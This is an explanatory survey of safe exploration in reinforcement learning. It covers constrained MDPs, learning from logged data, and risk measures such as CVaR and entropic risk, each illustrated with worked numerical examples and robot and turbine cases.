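# Risk-based exploration and safety policies learned from logged data in reinforcement learning

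## Background on exploration, logged data and safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to control a system by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for what follows. A bad trial is harmless in a game or simulator but can break real equipment. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) takes its example from the control of gas turbines. The operator wants as much power as possible, but at high output the combustion chamber begins to hum, and heavy humming can damage the machine. An agent that tries fuel settings at random will eventually set off the humming, yet it cannot simply avoid high output, because high output earns the reward.

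Two approaches address this problem, and they can be combined. In risk-based exploration, the agent keeps experimenting but estimates the risk of each action before trying it. The other approach uses logged data. Many plants already run under an ordinary controller, and their logs record what the machine did under many settings. An algorithm can learn a policy from these logs without controlling the turbine. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A safety policy is one whose task is to keep the system within its safety limits. It can run the plant alone or serve as a backup policy that takes over when another policy is about to do something too risky.

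People who train real robots routinely deal with damage from exploratory actions. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a small four-legged robot that learns to walk from scratch in about an hour. For one of their two learning algorithms, they cut the opening phase of purely random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly because random actions could harm the robot. Even so, during the project feet wore through, a hip cover fractured, leg housings cracked, and one leg broke during a learning run, though a missing screw may have contributed to the break. Their main protection was mechanical, with oversized motors and joint limits that keep the legs from hitting each other. They expect more complex robots to need much more protection. Robots with continuous motor commands usually explore by adding fresh random noise to the command at every time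 step. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports, from work with three real robots, that this causes jerky motion, which wears the motors and can damage them.

### Markov decision processes and random exploration

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the turbine, a state might consist of the fuel setting and the strength of the humming, and the actions might be to lower, hold or raise the fuel setting.

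The return of a run of $H$ steps is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. If the agent knew the action values of the best policy, it could choose the action with the highest value in every state. At the start it has only poor estimates, which it improves by exploring, that is, by trying actions that do not look best. Two simple exploration rules are very common.

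Under the epsilon-greedy rule the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random. Under the Boltzmann rule, also known as softmax, every action has a probability that rises with its estimated value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/T)}{\sum_{b}\exp(Q(s,b)/T)},$$

where the temperature $T$ sets how random the choice is. At a high temperature all actions are nearly equally likely; at a low one the agent almost always takes the best-looking action.

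Hans and colleagues call an action fatal if it has a positive probability of leading to a transition whose reward is below a fixed safety threshold. An epsilon-greedy agent with $|A|$ actions takes each one, including any fatal one, with probability at least $\varepsilon/|A|$ at every step. With ten actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that minimum is 1 percent per step. If a fatal action is available at every step, the agent has at least a 63 percent chance of taking one within 100 steps.

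Real settings can be less cautious than this. In one set of runs, the walking robot of Lupu and colleagues chose among eight leg movements every half second, with $\varepsilon = 0.255$. A run lasted 80 minutes, or 9,600 decisions, so random choice alone would have selected each movement about 300 times. The robot could withstand this, but a machine that one of the eight movements would have destroyed would not have lasted the first few minutes.

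The Boltzmann rule makes bad actions rarer but never rules them out, because an exponential is never zero. Take two actions with estimated values 1 and −2. At temperature 1 the agent picks the worse one about 4.7 percent of the time, and at temperature 0.5 about 0.25 percent. These figures assume that the agent already knows how bad the action is. If both estimates start out equal, it initially picks the worse action half the time. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) points out that an agent that learns only from its own random trials has to visit a bad state before it can mark the state as bad.

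Reducing the randomness does not solve this problem. Hans and colleagues note that fatal transitions are especially hard to avoid when the optimal policy is itself unsafe, because the greedy, non-random choice then leads into danger. Both rules rest on the assumption that the agent may accept any short-term loss for long-term gain. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* rejects that assumption for robots and other safety-critical systems, where one unsafe action may cause system failure.

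### Costs, budgets and three different demands

One could subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong. But how large? Too small a penalty and the agent will pay it; too large and the agent may learn to do nothing at all. The more usual course is to keep harm apart from reward, in a signal of its own. A cost $c(s,a)$ counts harm or violations, and a cost budget $d$ is the most of it that the designer allows. An MDP with such a cost and budget is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and its standard problem is

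$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still states the problem in essentially this form. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), the formulation is appealing partly because total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward. An algorithm can therefore combine the two into a single signal, reward minus a multiple of cost, and adjust the multiple until the policy meets the budget.

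"Safe" in this sense means safe on average, and people often read more into it. Suppose that the cost is 1 for every step that the system spends in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in a run. A designer might make any of these demands:

- a limit on expected total cost, $\mathbb{E}[N] \le d$;
- a limit on the probability of any violation, $\mathbb{P}(N \ge 1) \le \delta$;
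- no violation at any step, $\mathbb{P}(N \ge 1) = 0$.

Whether a policy counts as safe depends on the type of constraint. Suppose a robot arm works beside a glass partition, and every step in which it touches the glass is unsafe. Policy A touches the glass in one run out of a hundred, but stays against it for 50 steps. Policy B touches it for a single step in every second run. Both average half an unsafe step per run, so both meet an expected-cost budget of 0.5. Only A meets a 1 percent limit on the probability of any violation, and neither meets a ban on violations.

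There is a one-way bridge between expected cost and the probability of a violation. The probability that at least one step is unsafe cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps, and that sum is the expected number of unsafe steps:

$$\mathbb{P}(N \ge 1) \;\le\; \sum_{t}\mathbb{P}(s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[N].$$

A designer who wants a violation probability of at most 1 percent can therefore set an expected-cost budget of 0.01 and use any CMDP algorithm. However, this also rules out some acceptable policies. Policy A meets the 1 percent limit exactly, but its expected cost is fifty times the budget. Wachi and colleagues call this substitution a conservative approximation. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two formulations are not equivalent, and they built a training method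 that handles the probability limit directly.

The three demands are equivalent when the tolerance is zero, because a count that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. They differ at any tolerance above zero. In practice, nobody can observe an expected cost, so Vignola and colleagues estimate it by averaging over a finite number of test runs. They state that their limit does not bound the cost of each run.

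A designer who wants that bound can require the total cost of every run to stay within the budget with probability one. This works as a step-by-step limit rather than a limit on average cost, because the agent starts with the whole budget, subtracts each cost as it occurs, and must fit every new cost into what remains. Wachi and colleagues use this method to turn the limit on each run's total into a limit at every step.

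According to the same survey, requiring near-certain safety usually lowers the reward. As a rule of thumb, *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard limits for cases where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a car collision or a breach of voltage limits in a power grid. It warns that hard limits require accurate models and tolerance for overcautious behaviour. Soft limits are enough where the system can recover, for example after going slightly too fast. The turbine could call for either kind of limit, depending on whether a spell of humming wears the machine a little or wrecks it.

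### Safety during learning and safety of the finished policy

An agent that learns online executes a series of policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ before it settles on one. Many CMDP algorithms aim to meet the budget only with the final policy, and they may exceed it many times during training. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but on a real turbine they defeat the purpose of the constraint. Vignola and colleagues therefore require every policy the agent executes to keep its expected cost within the budget.

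This question of timing is separate from the choice among the three demands, so a guarantee can be strong on one and weak on the other. Vignola and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds, with high probability, in every episode of learning, but it covers only an average cost. Mestres and colleagues can limit the probability of any violation, and they prove that a policy that starts out safe will, with high probability, stay close to that limit throughout training. The confidence level of this guarantee falls as the number of updates grows, and the version they ran does not meet some of the theorem's assumptions. They trained the policies in simulation and then transferred them to a humanoid robot and a small drone without further learning, so the safety of the finished policy was what mattered on the real machines.

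Safety from the first step also requires the agent to have some prior knowledge, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without knowing anything about how the system responds. Vignola and colleagues therefore assume a rough prior model and at least one policy that is safe under every version of the system compatible with that model. They say the model might come from a simulator or an existing set of recorded data.

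### Learning from logged data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded data, with no new trials. The data are a log of transitions $(s, a, r, c, s')$: the state, the action taken, the reward and cost that followed, and the next state. The behaviour policy is whatever produced these actions. It may be an industrial controller, a human operator, an earlier learning agent, or several of these in turn, and the person analysing the log may not know which.

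Wachi and colleagues count all offline methods as inherently safe during training because the algorithm never acts on the real system while it learns. That is true, but the finished policy must also be safe when it runs the system. The log contains outcomes only for actions that the behaviour policy took, so the estimated value of any other action is a guess extrapolated from those records. For example, if a cautious operator never ran a turbine hard, the log contains little data on how the turbine behaves under heavy load. Researchers call an action out-of-distribution if it rarely or never appears in the log for a given state.

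The choice among the three demands also applies to offline methods. Of the six offline methods that Wachi and colleagues listed in 2024, five limited expected total cost. None of the six limited the probability of any violation or forbade violations outright.

### The 2015 division of the field

Risk-based exploration and safety policies learned from logged data share a history, and the usual starting point is the 2015 survey by García and Fernández. They defined safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters "during the learning and/or deployment processes". They divided the field's methods into two groups according to what each method changes.

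The first kind of method changes the objective. Instead of maximising expected return alone, the agent maximises its worst-case return, its return minus a measure of risk, or its return under a constraint, as in a CMDP. The survey found that most of this work aimed to produce a safe policy by the end of learning, with little attention to what happened during learning. The second kind keeps the objective and changes the exploration, either by giving the agent outside knowledge or by using a measure of risk to guide its choice of actions. The survey acknowledges that the two kinds overlap, since an agent with a new objective will also explore differently.

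Risk-based exploration belongs on the exploration side. It was a tiny area in 2015, when the survey's overview listed only two works under "risk-directed exploration", by Law in 2005 and by Gehring and Precup in 2013. García and Fernández also identified the main weakness of these methods, which is that the agent has to learn which actions are risky while it explores, so it is least protected in the early steps. They classified the 2008 turbine work separately, under advice from a teacher, with the backup policy acting as the teacher.

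Safety policies learned from logs are harder to place in the survey's division. The closest precedent it covers is deriving a policy from demonstrations, which García and Fernández described as offline and hence safe. Abbeel and Ng had done this for helicopter control. They recorded a teacher's flights, learned a model of the helicopter's dynamics from the recordings, and computed a policy from the model before trying it on the real aircraft. Later offline methods that add a cost budget also change the objective, so they belong to both halves of the division. García and Fernández identified two limits of learning from demonstrations. The quality of the demonstrations limits the quality of the policy, and the demonstrations offer no guidance in states they don't cover. For such states, they suggested that the agent call on a teacher, which could be a person or a simple controller.

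## Ways of measuring risk

Researchers have proposed several numerical measures of risk, which can rank the same two actions differently. Suppose that action A has a cost of 0 with probability 0.95 and 20 with probability 0.05, while action B always has a cost of 2. The mean cost is 1 for A and 2 for B, so an agent that minimises expected cost always picks A and incurs a cost of 20 about once in twenty tries. Below, $X$ stands for total cost. Papers that work with reward use the same measures with the signs reversed.

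### The probability of reaching a fatal state

The most direct measure is the probability of disaster. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, mark out a set $\Phi$ of error states, each of which ends the run, and define the risk of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ as

$$\rho^\pi(s) = \mathbb{P}\big(s_t \in \Phi \text{ for some } t \mid s_0 = s,\ \pi\big).$$

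Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's yield, and they think it is wrong to express an explosion in units of yield when lives are at stake. The agent therefore maximises return while keeping the probability of an error, $\rho$, below a limit $\omega$ that the user sets. A run ends at its first error, so it has either 0 or 1 errors, and the expected number of errors equals $\rho$. This lets an algorithm learn $\rho$ as an ordinary expected total cost, and many later safety critics use the same idea.

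Their algorithm starts with the safest policy it can find and gradually increases the weight on reward until the risk in some state exceeds the limit. They tested it on a six-by-six grid with error states along two edges, where 21 percent of moves did not go in the intended direction and the risk limit was 13 percent. The policy learned without regard to risk had an average value of 0.46 but exceeded the limit in two squares. The safest policy had a value of 0.442 and stayed within the limit in every square outside the error states. The algorithm's policy lay between these two and also stayed within the limit everywhere.

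In the choice between A and B, the result depends on whether a cost of 20 counts as fatal. If it does, A has a 5 percent risk, which is acceptable under a 10 percent limit but not under a 1 percent limit. If it does not, both actions have zero risk. The measure's main defect is that it ignores harm less severe than the listed errors. As García and Fernández note, the agent also learns this risk only by visiting error states repeatedly, a drawback the measure shares with random exploration.

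### Variance and the worst case

A variance penalty does not require a list of errors. The agent minimises $\mathbb{E}[X] + k\,\mathrm{Var}[X]$, where $k$ sets the weight on variance. The variance is 19 for A and 0 for B, so the agent chooses B once $k$ exceeds 1/19. In the thesis *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Law (2005) lists the objections that variance can understate rare, severe losses and that it penalises better-than-expected outcomes as much as worse ones, then proposes a measure based on entropy.

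A third action illustrates the objection about good luck. It costs 2 with probability 0.95 and earns 18 with probability 0.05. It never costs more than B, so nobody should prefer B to it. But its mean cost is 1 and its variance is 19, exactly as for A, so any $k$ large enough to rule out A also rules out this action. Low variance does not guarantee safety either. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid, a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no more variance than one that headed for the goals as fast as possible.

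Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed judging a policy by its worst possible total cost, which is 20 for A and 2 for B. Heger's algorithm is a variant of Q-learning, the standard method for learning action values. Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate part of the way towards each new outcome and so averages over them. Heger's version, written for rewards, keeps the lowest value it has met:

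$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big(\hat Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\Big).$$

The estimate can fall but never rise. The main defect of using the worst case is that it leaves out probabilities. If A lost 20 only once in a million tries, its worst case would still be a loss of 20, and the agent would still give up 2 every time to avoid it.

In 2003, Gaskett tested Heger's worst-case learner in a grid world with a cliff, where movement was partly random. According to Law, when the agent always took the action that looked best, it learned to jump off the cliff from the starting square. Walking carried some chance of a fall, so its worst case was a few steps followed by a fall, and jumping at once avoided the penalty for those steps. A worst-case learner is cautious only if some action can rule out disaster. Otherwise, it treats a small chance of disaster as a certainty and has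 no reason to keep that chance small. When Gaskett made the agent explore with epsilon-greedy choices, it found a path very close to the edge, which was not cautious either.

Gaskett's own compromise values the next state at a weighted average of the values of its best and worst actions. With equal weights, it was about as pessimistic as Heger's method, though the agent sometimes reached the goal. Heger had also suggested a milder version that ignores bad outcomes whose probability is below a chosen level. At a level of 10 percent, however, this version ignores A's 5 percent chance of losing 20 and treats A as having no loss.

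### Measures between the mean and the worst case

Mihatsch and Neuneier changed how the agent learns from surprises. The surprise after an action is the temporal difference $\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$, the gap between what the agent now expects and what it expected before. Q-learning adds a fraction of $\delta$ to its estimate. In their 2002 method, the agent first reweights it:

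$$\chi^\kappa(\delta) = \begin{cases}(1-\kappa)\,\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0,\\ (1+\kappa)\,\delta & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $\kappa$ between −1 and 1. A positive $\kappa$ makes bad surprises count for more than good ones. The estimate for A settles at the cost $c$ where the two kinds of surprise balance, $0.95(1-\kappa)c = 0.05(1+\kappa)(20-c)$, which gives

$$c = \frac{1+\kappa}{1-0.9\kappa}.$$

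The value of action A is its mean, 1, at $\kappa = 0$, about 2.7 at $\kappa = 0.5$ and 10 at $\kappa = 0.9$. It approaches the worst case of 20 as $\kappa$ approaches 1. Action B stays at 2 for every $\kappa$, because it has no surprises once the agent has learned its cost. *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* explains, for a wider family of such methods, that transforming the surprises in effect transforms both the rewards and the transition probabilities. For example, at $\kappa = 0.9$ the agent values A as if the loss had a probability of 50 percent.

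The main defect is that $\kappa$ has no clear interpretation. Geibel and Wysotzki remark that nobody can write down its effect on the value function explicitly. Mihatsch and Neuneier suggested keeping $\kappa$ small until learning converges and then raising it, but this makes the agent least cautious early in learning, when it has the least knowledge.

Entropic risk, also called exponential risk, is an older measure. It gives large costs exponentially more weight:

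$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta X}\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\theta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[X] \quad \text{for small } \theta > 0.$$

For A it equals 1.65 at $\theta = 0.05$, 2.77 at $\theta = 0.1$ and 17.0 at $\theta = 1$. The variance approximation on the right gives only 1.95 at $\theta = 0.1$ and would still favour A over B, so the full formula gives the rare loss more weight. The full formula also treats large gains properly. At $\theta = 0.1$ the third action, with its chance of earning 18, scores 1.56 and beats B. The drawback is another parameter that is hard to choose and depends on the units, since switching from dollars to cents requires dividing $\theta$ by 100.

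Conditional value at risk (CVaR) has a parameter that is easier to interpret. It is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. In the form that Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, give for discrete outcomes, rewritten for costs, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \min_\nu \Big\{ \nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\nu)^+\big] \Big\},$$

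where $(X-\nu)^+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds $\nu$, or zero if it does not. With $\alpha = 0.1$, half of A's worst tenth consists of losses of 20 and the other half of zeros, so its CVaR is 10. For B it is 2. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses an equivalent description in which an adversary shifts the probabilities against the agent but may multiply none by more than $1/\alpha$. Here the adversary raises the chance of A's loss from 5 to 50 percent.

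In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) explain that the tail matters when there is a cost budget because limiting only the expected cost may leave prohibitively large values in the tail. CVaR is limited in a single decision because it ignores everything outside the tail. If the tail is the worst tenth of outcomes, two actions with the same worst tenth get the same CVaR, however much their other outcomes differ.

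How cautious an agent is depends as much on the setting as on the measure:

| Measure | Setting | B is the better choice when |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | none | never |
| Probability of a fatal state, if a cost of 20 is fatal | limit $\omega$ | $\omega$ is below 5 percent |
| Variance penalty | weight $k$ | $k$ is above 0.053 |
| Worst case | none | always |
| Weighted surprises | $\kappa$ | $\kappa$ is above 0.36 |
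| Entropic risk | $\theta$ | $\theta$ is above 0.069 |
| CVaR | tail fraction $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ is below 50 percent |

### CVaR over several steps

CVaR becomes harder to use when costs build up over time. Suppose that a first step costs 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, whatever the agent does. The system then reaches the same state in either case, and the agent chooses between A and B. There are four possible plans:

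| Plan for the second step | Worst-10-percent CVaR of the total cost |
|---|---|
| Always B | 12 |
| Always A | 15.5 |
| A after the early loss, B otherwise | 11 |
| B after the early loss, A otherwise | 15.6 |

The best plan is to choose A after the early loss and B otherwise. Under this plan, the runs with the early loss are exactly the worst tenth. CVaR averages the losses within that tenth, so in those runs A's mean loss of 1 is better than B's 2. In the other runs, losing 20 would push the run into the tail, so the agent should choose B, the safer action. Because the state at the second step is the same in both cases, the agent can follow this plan only if it also remembers how much it has already lost.

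An agent that minimises CVaR step by step takes B at the second step regardless of the past, because B has a CVaR of 2 and A has a CVaR of 10. The CVaR of its total cost is then 12 instead of 11. An agent that adopted the best plan and then recalculated after the early loss would also switch to B. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) calls a policy time consistent if, at every stage and given the history so far, the rest of the policy is still optimal. The best plan is not time consistent if the agent applies the same 10 percent CVaR afresh at the second step.

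One of two ways to give the agent the memory it needs is to add the running cost to the state. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) does this with a policy that depends on the ordinary state and one extra number. In the example, with $\nu$ fixed at 10 in the CVaR formula, the agent minimises its expected overspend beyond 10. The early loss uses up this allowance, so A then overspends by 1 on average and B by 2. After a lucky start, B does not overspend, while A overspends by 0.5 on average. The agent therefore chooses A after the early loss and B after a lucky start, which matches the best plan.

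The other way is to keep track of the risk level. It starts at 0.1, rises to 1 after the early loss, where the agent minimises the mean, and falls to 0 after a lucky start, where it minimises the worst case. Risk levels stay between 0 and 1, so they are easier to compute with than an unbounded running cost. But Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, show that the usual algorithm of this kind can make policies look safer than they are, because the value it computes for a policy is sometimes better than the policy's true CVaR and never worse. They also prove that one policy of this kind cannot always work for every initial risk level. In their two-step counterexample, agents that start at levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with the level at 0.5, yet each needs a different action there. They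 advise training a separate policy for each target level.

The best plan may not suit a designer who cares about safety, because it makes the agent bolder after a loss and more cautious after good luck. Gagne and Dayan observed the added caution in a simulated walk past a lava pit. The agent that minimised the risk of the whole trip took a riskier route at first and then, having survived, kept further from the pit. Boldness after a loss could be a problem if the loss was damage to a machine, since the owner may strongly want to avoid even a 5 percent chance of further damage.

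Nested CVaR applies CVaR at every step to the cost of that step plus the CVaR of what follows. It is time consistent and needs no memory, but its caution compounds with each step. Gagne and Dayan consider an agent that receives a reward of 1 if it survives a series of steps, each with a 5 percent chance of ending the run. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that 5 percent fills half the tail, so the agent treats it as 50 percent. The agent values the reward at 0.5 from one step away and 0.25 from two. From ten steps away it values the reward at about 0.001, although it would survive all ten about 60 percent of the time. In the grid with the lava pit, the nested agent walked straight to the far side before crossing.

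### The numerical trouble with entropic risk

With entropic risk, an agent does not need to remember past costs when later costs are not discounted. Since $e^{\theta(x+y)} = e^{\theta x}e^{\theta y}$, past costs multiply the score of every remaining option by the same factor, so they do not change which option is best. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives conditions under which an optimal policy for undiscounted totals depends only on the current state. With discounting, the best action can also depend on the time step.

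The entropic risk measure is numerically hard to estimate. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) write the measure for reward as $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta G}]$, where $G$ is the total reward and a negative $\beta$ makes the agent cautious. Estimating the logarithm from samples gives a biased answer, so earlier methods trained a neural network to predict the exponential $e^{\beta G}$ instead. With a total reward of 200 and $\beta = -1$, that exponential is about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the training signal vanishes. With $\beta = 1$ it is about $10^{87}$, far above the largest number the format can hold, so the training signal explodes.

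Their method is an actor-critic algorithm, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their value. The critic outputs the logarithm of the exponential. If $x$ is its prediction and $y$ the target from the next step, the size of the training update is proportional to

$$e^{x}(e^{x}-e^{y}) = e^{\,x+\max(x,y)}\,f(x,y),$$

where $f$ always lies between −1 and 1. All the danger is now in the leading exponential. Granados and Pacheco subtract a constant from its exponent, which rescales the update, and clip extreme values. The actor then follows the gradient of the critic's logarithm, so it never handles the exponential.

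On CartPole, the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, they tried four values of $\beta$ from −1 to 1. The stabilised critic led to an optimal policy for all four, but directly predicting the exponential did so for only one. They then added random noise to the reward in part of the course for each of three simulated walking and swimming robots. Their agents learned to spend little time in the noisy part and beat an earlier entropic actor-critic on every task. The agents did about as well overall as a method that penalises variation in reward, and better on the four-legged Ant.

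The "risky" regions contained zero-mean noise and no physical danger, so these results show aversion to variability more than avoidance of harm. The agents also explored by adding random noise to their actions, which does not make the learning phase safer. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that $\beta$ needs tuning for each task and that some instability may remain.

### Risk from randomness and risk from ignorance

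All the calculations for A and B assumed that the agent knows the probabilities. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* points out that traditional definitions of risk measures also assume a known model. They therefore capture aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains however much data the agent collects, but not epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. This is true of the probability of a fatal state, variance, Heger's worst case, entropic risk and CVaR.

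An agent that has tried A twenty times has a 36 percent chance of never having seen the loss. In that case, the mean, variance, worst case and CVaR in its records are all zero, and A looks better on every measure computed from those records.

One way to account for ignorance is to take the worst case over models instead of outcomes. The agent keeps a set $\mathcal{P}$ of models that are consistent with its data and solves

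$$\min_\pi \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}[X].$$

Suppose the agent knows that A might cause a loss of 20 but not how often. After twenty tries without a loss, a standard 95 percent confidence bound still allows a loss probability of up to 14 percent. The expected loss from A could then be as high as 2.8, so the agent picks B. If it knew that the probability was 5 percent, the set would contain a single model and the agent would pick A, because this criterion accounts for uncertainty about the model but averages over the randomness within each model. An agent that can assign a probability to each model can account for both kinds of uncertainty by computing the CVaR over models and outcomes together.

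In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an idealised agent that plans for the worst case among a set of models, with a parameter that sets how many models it considers. They take this approach because nobody can list all the bad outcomes in a complex environment in advance. They recognise that such pessimism discourages exploration. In the example, 29 tries without a loss would bring the upper bound on A's expected cost below 2. An agent that switches to B after 20 tries never makes the other nine, so it never learns that A has the lower expected cost.

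## Choosing exploratory actions by their risk

An exploring agent has to judge risk with estimates it is still learning. It can use them to choose risky actions less often, or refuse an action until there is enough evidence that the action is safe. Some researchers instead direct the agent towards uncertain actions, because otherwise it may never learn which of them are safe.

### Risk in the Boltzmann rule

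Law objected that earlier risk-averse methods, such as Heger's, change the action values themselves, so the agent no longer knows what an action is worth in the long run. In Law's method the agent learns $Q$ as usual, and risk matters only when it picks an action. The risk of an action is

$$\mathrm{Risk}(s,a) = w\,H(s,a) - (1-w)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[r(s,a)]}{\max_b |\mathbb{E}[r(s,b)]|},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the action's outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The second term raises the risk of actions with a poor expected immediate reward. The agent then combines safety and value in a risk-adjusted utility,

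$$U(s,a) = p\,\big(1-\mathrm{Risk}(s,a)\big) + (1-p)\,Q(s,a),$$

and uses $U$ instead of $Q$ in the Boltzmann rule.

If two actions have the same $Q$ but risks of 0.6 and 0.4, their safety terms with $p = 0.6$ are 0.24 and 0.36. At a temperature of 0.05, this gap of 0.12 cuts the riskier action's probability from 50 percent to about 8 percent. Since $Q$ has a weight of only 0.4, the riskier action needs a $Q$ advantage of 0.3 to be equally likely. This is a large advantage in Law's test worlds, where the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling off a cliff.

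As a side effect, the risk-adjusted rule can choose worse actions more often. If two actions are equally risky and their values differ by 0.2, the ordinary Boltzmann rule picks the worse one 1.8 percent of the time at this temperature, while the risk-adjusted rule picks it 17 percent of the time. This happens because the risk-adjusted rule puts a smaller weight on $Q$, which has the same effect as a higher temperature. Law noticed that bad actions became more likely but attributed this to the safety term, which can be positive even for risky actions. Adding an equal amount to every action, however, doesn't change the Boltzmann probabilities.

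Entropy is also a crude measure of danger. An action that always ends in a fall has zero entropy, so only the reward term can raise its measured risk. In a grid with a patch of slippery ground, an agent that measured risk by entropy alone stayed far from the patch, while one that used only the reward term passed much closer. The ordinary Boltzmann agent learned a path straight across the patch.

Law's main tests used two 20-by-20 grids, one with a cliff near the agent's route and one with the cliff far away. In both, moves went astray 20 percent of the time. Because expected reward one step ahead gives little warning, the agent computed risk over two steps. When it had a correct model of the grid from the start, intermediate values of $p$ worked best and improved scores from the first episodes. At $p = 1$, where the agent considered only risk, it wandered for tens of thousands of steps, and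 about 70 percent of its training episodes ended in a fall. It avoided immediate danger at each step but stayed in the grid so long that it eventually slipped over the edge.

Without a model, the agent has to estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from its own experience. It then needed about twice as many episodes to reach the same training score. Its final policy could be worse than an ordinary Boltzmann agent's near the cliff, though it was still better with the distant cliff. These results are for Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that learns the value of the actions the agent actually takes. The drop in performance was smaller with Q-learning. Part of the problem is that an action tried once has only one recorded outcome, so its estimated entropy is zero and it looks predictable even if its outcomes vary.

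The method therefore needs a usable model, and the agent may fall while learning one. Law also concedes that the agent may never reach a goal that lies beyond a cliff. Animals face a similar problem. In an experiment the thesis describes, yellow-eyed juncos could choose between three seeds for certain and an even chance of six or none. They took the certain seeds at 19°C but gambled at 1°C, when three seeds no longer covered the energy they used. Law suggests that an agent could likewise change $p$ with its circumstances, but tests only fixed values.

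### A bonus for predictable outcomes

Gehring and Precup's 2013 method needs no model of the environment. It uses the temporal difference $\delta$, the agent's surprise after an action. If an action keeps producing large surprises, good or bad, they call it hard to control. The agent keeps a running score for each action,

$$C(s,a) \leftarrow C(s,a) - \alpha'\big(|\delta| + C(s,a)\big),$$

where $\alpha'$ is a learning rate. The score settles at minus the average size of the surprises. When the agent chooses an action, it adds $\omega C(s,a)$ to the action's value, with $\omega$ setting how much predictability matters. For example, if surprises average 0.5 after one action and 0.1 after another, and $\omega = 1$, the first needs an advantage of 0.4 in $Q$ to compete.

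García and Fernández report that the method worked on a simulated helicopter-hovering task. The method assumes that unpredictable outcomes indicate danger, which is reasonable for a helicopter near the limit of control. However, unexpectedly good outcomes lower the score as much as unexpectedly bad ones, and a crash that the agent has learned to expect does not lower it. If scores start at zero, an untried action also looks perfectly controllable. The agent has to experience bad outcomes before the bonus can steer it away from them, so this method too allows violations during learning.

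### Requiring confidence that the risk is low

A Bayesian agent can tell an action it knows to be safe from one it has hardly tried. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) give the agent a Dirichlet distribution over the transition probabilities for each state and action. The agent starts with a count $\alpha_j$ for each possible next state $j$, which expresses its prior belief, and adds 1 whenever it observes that transition. If $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the counts, the expected probability of reaching state $j$ is $\alpha_j/\alpha_0$, and the variance of that probability shrinks as the counts grow.

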